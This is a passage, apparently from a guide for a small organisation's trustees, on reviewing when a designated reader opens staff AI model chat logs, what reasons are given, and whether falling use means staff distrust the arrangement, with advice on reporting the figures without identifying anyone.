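|---|---|---|
| Number of openings | Emails asking for approval, compared with the AI company's records where the plan has them | The two don't match |
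| Reasons | The same emails | A reason that isn't in the notice, or the same member again and again |
| Outcomes | The reader's note at the end of each case | Most searches found nothing, or a member never heard about one |
| Openings with no recorded reason | Whatever is left over from the comparison | Even one |
| Members moving to personal accounts | Usage totals, and a question at a staff meeting | Use falls after a new notice, a new reader or an opening |

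A year without any openings may mean that nobody needed to read anything, or that somebody read without asking. A reviewer who has only the emails can't tell which.

A fall in use is just as ambiguous. If eleven of the fourteen staff used the assistant last spring and only six did this spring, those who stopped may distrust the reader, or they may have found a better chatbot. The reviewer can ask them, after promising that nobody will get into trouble for their answer. If several say they moved to their own accounts because of the reader, the trustees should reconsider who reads the logs and why.

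The reviewer should tell staff how many times logs were opened, but leave out the reasons if they would identify someone. For example, "One, for a missing payment" points to the bookkeeper. If three years pass without anyone using one of the reasons listed in the notice, the trustees should consider removing it.
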